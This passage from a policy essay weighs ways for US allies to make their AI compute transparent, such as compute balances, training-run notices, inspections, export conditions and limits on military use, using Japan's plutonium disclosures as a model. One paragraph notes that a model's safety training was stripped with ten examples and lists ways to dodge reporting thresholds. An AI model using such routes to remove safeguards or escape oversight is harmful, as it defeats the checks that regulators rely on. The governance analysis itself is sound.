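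| Limits on use | Non-nuclear principles | Military limits as one kind of rule to verify (Baker and colleagues) | Precise definitions, set in law |

### A yearly public compute balance

Each year a government would publish how many accelerators the country had at the start, how many arrived, how many left or went out of service, and how many remained. With invented figures:

100,000 + 40,000 imported − 3,000 exported − 7,000 scrapped = 130,000

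Because chips differ in speed, the government would have to convert its chip count into a common unit, such as H100 equivalents. It should count chips from the day they arrive, whether or not they are switched on, to avoid an omission like Japan's, which left 640 kg of plutonium out of its figures because officials regarded fuel in a stopped reactor as already in use. It would also need to list separately the chips that the country rents abroad and the chips at home that foreigners rent.

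Rounding chip counts would matter less than rounding plutonium figures does, at least at first. A government that rounded to the nearest 1,000 chips could hide up to 500, which would take about 16 years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. But if training became three times as efficient every year, after four years the same 500 chips could produce an equally capable model in about ten weeks. The published figures would therefore have to become more exact over time.

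The balance would probably be most useful to Washington, which could compare a country's declared imports with American companies' sales. If 5,000 chips were missing, officials would have a reason to look for smugglers. Independent analysts could look for inconsistencies, as one did with Japan's plutonium. China would learn something about the size of the programme but little about its purpose, and it might cite the total as evidence of a threat, as it does with Japan's 44.4 tonnes of plutonium.

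Collecting the figures would take little work, because companies already know how many chips they own. They might object to showing competitors how fast they are expanding, in which case the government could give ranges for each company and an exact national total. The simplest way to cheat would be to rent chips abroad through a company with no obvious link to the state. The country hosting those chips would therefore have to report them too, so that the two countries' figures could be compared, much as the IAEA can compare one state's exports of nuclear equipment with another's imports.

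### A stated purpose for large clusters and training runs

Belfield suggests that companies should first have to notify their government of any frontier training run. Later they might have to submit evidence about the expected capabilities and risks, their security, and their plans for testing. Eventually they might need a regulator's approval before starting a run, as companies do for rocket launches. He expects the burden to be modest, since only a few companies can carry out such runs, and only once or twice a year.

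To reassure other countries, the government could publish a summary of each notice. The summary might give the owner, the approximate size of the run, the intended users, and whether the armed forces would have access to the model. After the run, the government would report what the company had done. Readers could then compare plans with results, as they can with Japan's yearly plans for using plutonium.

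Japan's case also shows that a stated purpose can reveal little. Its rule against holding plutonium "for no specific purpose" let companies keep fuel for more than a decade without using it. A computing cluster described as "for research" could serve almost any project, so the description would need to include dates and named users to be informative.

A model's purpose can also change after training. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers weakened a commercial model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. Adapting a civilian model for military work would take more effort than that, but probably much less than training the model did. Ansari lists other ways around a reporting threshold, such as splitting a training run between places with separate reporting rules, or training a new model on the answers of an existing one.

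This measure would most benefit the country's own regulators and its allies. A rival would have little reason to believe the first few statements, but it might give later ones more weight if the statements proved accurate for years, particularly if employees could safely report false ones. Companies would reveal their plans to competitors, although the government could delay publication until a run had begun.

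### Outside inspection with short-notice access

In Belfield's plan, auditors would first receive anonymised reports of how data centres use their chips. They could also send mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips, without seeing any of the chips' work. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. Visits would come later, and an international agency would eventually run its own trial inspections. Baker and colleagues add interviews with staff, which need no new technology but work only if people taking part in a violation cannot lie convincingly.

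Short-notice inspections would reveal less in a data centre than in a nuclear plant. When IAEA inspectors arrive at two hours' notice, traces of plutonium are still on the equipment, but a data centre operator could replace a forbidden training run with a permitted one within minutes. Inspectors would therefore need sealed records of what the chips had run before the visit, as well as the right to enter.

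An ally could still offer to host a trial. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes, possibly with the safety institutes. Japan set a precedent when it let the IAEA test the Additional Protocol at two Japanese research centres before the protocol became binding. A publicly owned machine such as Isambard-AI would be a sensible place to start, because it probably holds fewer commercial secrets than a leading company's data centre. Jiji Press' *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026) reports that Japan wants to host an AI summit soon, and Japan could use it to invite other countries to take part in the trial.

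Inspection has the best chance of convincing a rival, but only if the rival trusts the inspectors. It would also burden companies more than publishing figures, because they would have to admit outsiders, protect their code during visits and perhaps install monitoring equipment. A government that wanted to cheat would use an undeclared site or move the work abroad.

### Conditions on American chips

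The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips. Ansari points out that the restrictions rely on officials being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, detect resale through third countries, and stop a banned customer from renting chips online. The restrictions provide no means of doing any of this. Agreements with allies could fill some of the gap by requiring each ally to report where its chips are, obtain American consent before reselling them, and allow checks on their use. Baker and colleagues argue that reliable checks could let Washington replace bans on whole countries with narrower rules, which would also allow American companies to sell more.

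Future chips might enforce the conditions themselves. Ansari describes a design in which each chip has a usage allowance that runs down as it works, and needs a new licence once the allowance is used up. No working prototype exists. Such chips would give Washington more power than it ever had over Japan's nuclear fuel, because a reactor keeps running on uranium already delivered. An ally might reasonably fear that a later American president would withhold licences during a trade dispute.

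GAO objected that nobody could judge in advance the risks of the 30-year consent Washington gave Japan. That objection applies even more strongly to AI, which changes much faster than nuclear technology. If training became three times as efficient every year, after three years the same chips could do work that once needed 27 times as many. A general permission that both sides reviewed every year would allow for such changes without making allies apply for each project. Washington should also offer similar terms to allies with similar records, to avoid the kind of resentment that Japan's reprocessing rights caused in South Korea.

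These conditions would reassure Washington but might worry China, which could count any chips under American control as American capacity. An ally could avoid the conditions by buying chips elsewhere, although few other suppliers can match the most advanced American designs. Finished models are a bigger loophole. The conditions on American uranium also cover the plutonium formed from it, but a similar rule for models trained on American chips would be hard to enforce because anyone with access to the weights can copy them.

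### Public limits on military and autonomous uses

A rival is likely to fear the military uses of allied AI most, and governments have promised least about those uses. One narrow exception came in 2022, when Britain, France and the United States told the other members of the NPT that humans would remain in control of all actions critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. An ally could go further by promising, for example, that no AI system would fire a weapon or attack another country's computer networks without human approval.

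The value of a promise to require human approval would depend on its wording. Japan's ban on the "introduction" of nuclear weapons failed for decades partly because the United States did not count visits by nuclear-armed warships as introduction. "Human approval" could be equally ambiguous. A government would have to say whether an officer must approve each target or may approve a thousand at once, and whether the promise covers AI agents that choose their own methods. A law would be harder to drop quietly than a cabinet policy like Japan's non-nuclear principles.

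The promise would mainly reassure the ally's own voters and some of its partners. China could not easily check it, because the evidence would be inside military systems that no ally would open to Chinese inspectors, and soldiers could break the rule in secret. The rule might also put the ally's forces at a disadvantage if an enemy let machines act faster. Even so, a government that openly repealed the law would give other countries some warning, as a state does when it announces that it is leaving the NPT.

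### Could openness help spies and saboteurs?

Some of the five measures would reveal far more sensitive information than others. Satellites can already find most large data centres, so publishing a national total would give a foreign intelligence service little that it could use in an attack. A list of what was being trained in each building would be much more dangerous, because thieves could use it to locate the best models and saboteurs could use it to identify the most important sites. Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could also hinder innovation and concentrate power among those who run it.

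Governments are already moving towards more secrecy in some areas. Six days after the Paris meeting, the US State Department released a declaration by the United States, Japan, Britain and seven other countries on protecting the technology and infrastructure behind AI. Jiji Press' *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026) describes the declaration as a message to China, reflecting concern that hostile states could gain military and intelligence advantages. Japan and Britain can honour both declarations by publishing national totals and safety test results while showing details of individual sites only to inspectors. Similarly, the IAEA sees far more of Japan's nuclear programme than the public does.

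The objection is strongest against inspection, because a company that cannot yet protect its weights from ordinary thieves should hesitate to admit a rival's experts. Governments could reasonably publish compute balances now and postpone the more intrusive inspections until security improves.

### Would a rival believe allied inspectors?

Suppose, using invented figures, that China thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that an ally has a secret military AI project, and that friendly inspectors would overlook a real one 80 per cent of the time. A clean report would lower China's estimate only to about 4 per cent, so China could see an inspection by the ally's partners as almost worthless.

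Japan has had this problem even with the IAEA, whose head in 2014 was a former Japanese diplomat. An AI inspection team drawn only from American allies would be even easier to dismiss. The host could invite inspectors from countries outside its alliances, or let China choose some of them from an agreed list. If China refused, its later complaints about secrecy would be less persuasive.

### When the leading powers disclose less

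American allies could also ask why they should go first. The United States and China have about nine-tenths of the capacity in large AI clusters, and neither signed the Paris Call. Even if every other country were completely open, most of the world's frontier AI would remain uncovered. Washington would be in a weak position to demand usage reports from Tokyo that it did not require from American companies.

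Allies could limit their risk by making some disclosures conditional. Each could publish its chip total without waiting for anyone else, since this would do it little harm, but offer inspections to any country that accepted inspections in return. Japan brought the Additional Protocol into force early and then had a better case for urging others to join. But its openness about plutonium did not stop China from ending its own reports, so allies should not expect a good example to be enough.

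### When companies hold the capability

Japan's government could require detailed accounts from the nuclear operators it already licensed, but most governments do not know exactly how many AI chips companies have on their territory or what the companies do with them. South Korea's undeclared uranium experiments show the danger of making declarations without knowing such details. A government would therefore need a law requiring companies to report this information before it could publish a reliable account of these chips and their uses. Japan likewise amended its reactor law before applying the Additional Protocol.

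Ownership makes this harder. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London but has an American parent. Britain signed the Paris Call, according to the Dutch list, but Google did not. A company can also train a model in one country, store it in another and sell access from a third. The simplest rule would be that chips are reported by both the country where they are located and the country where their owner is based, with a note to prevent double counting.

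Private ownership may also make some allied programmes less threatening. A government that wanted to turn commercial clusters to military use would need the cooperation of companies, engineers and foreign customers, some of whom might object publicly. This check would be weak where a company depended heavily on defence contracts or the law let ministers take over its data centres in an emergency. To reassure others, a government could publish those contracts and emergency powers alongside its chip totals.
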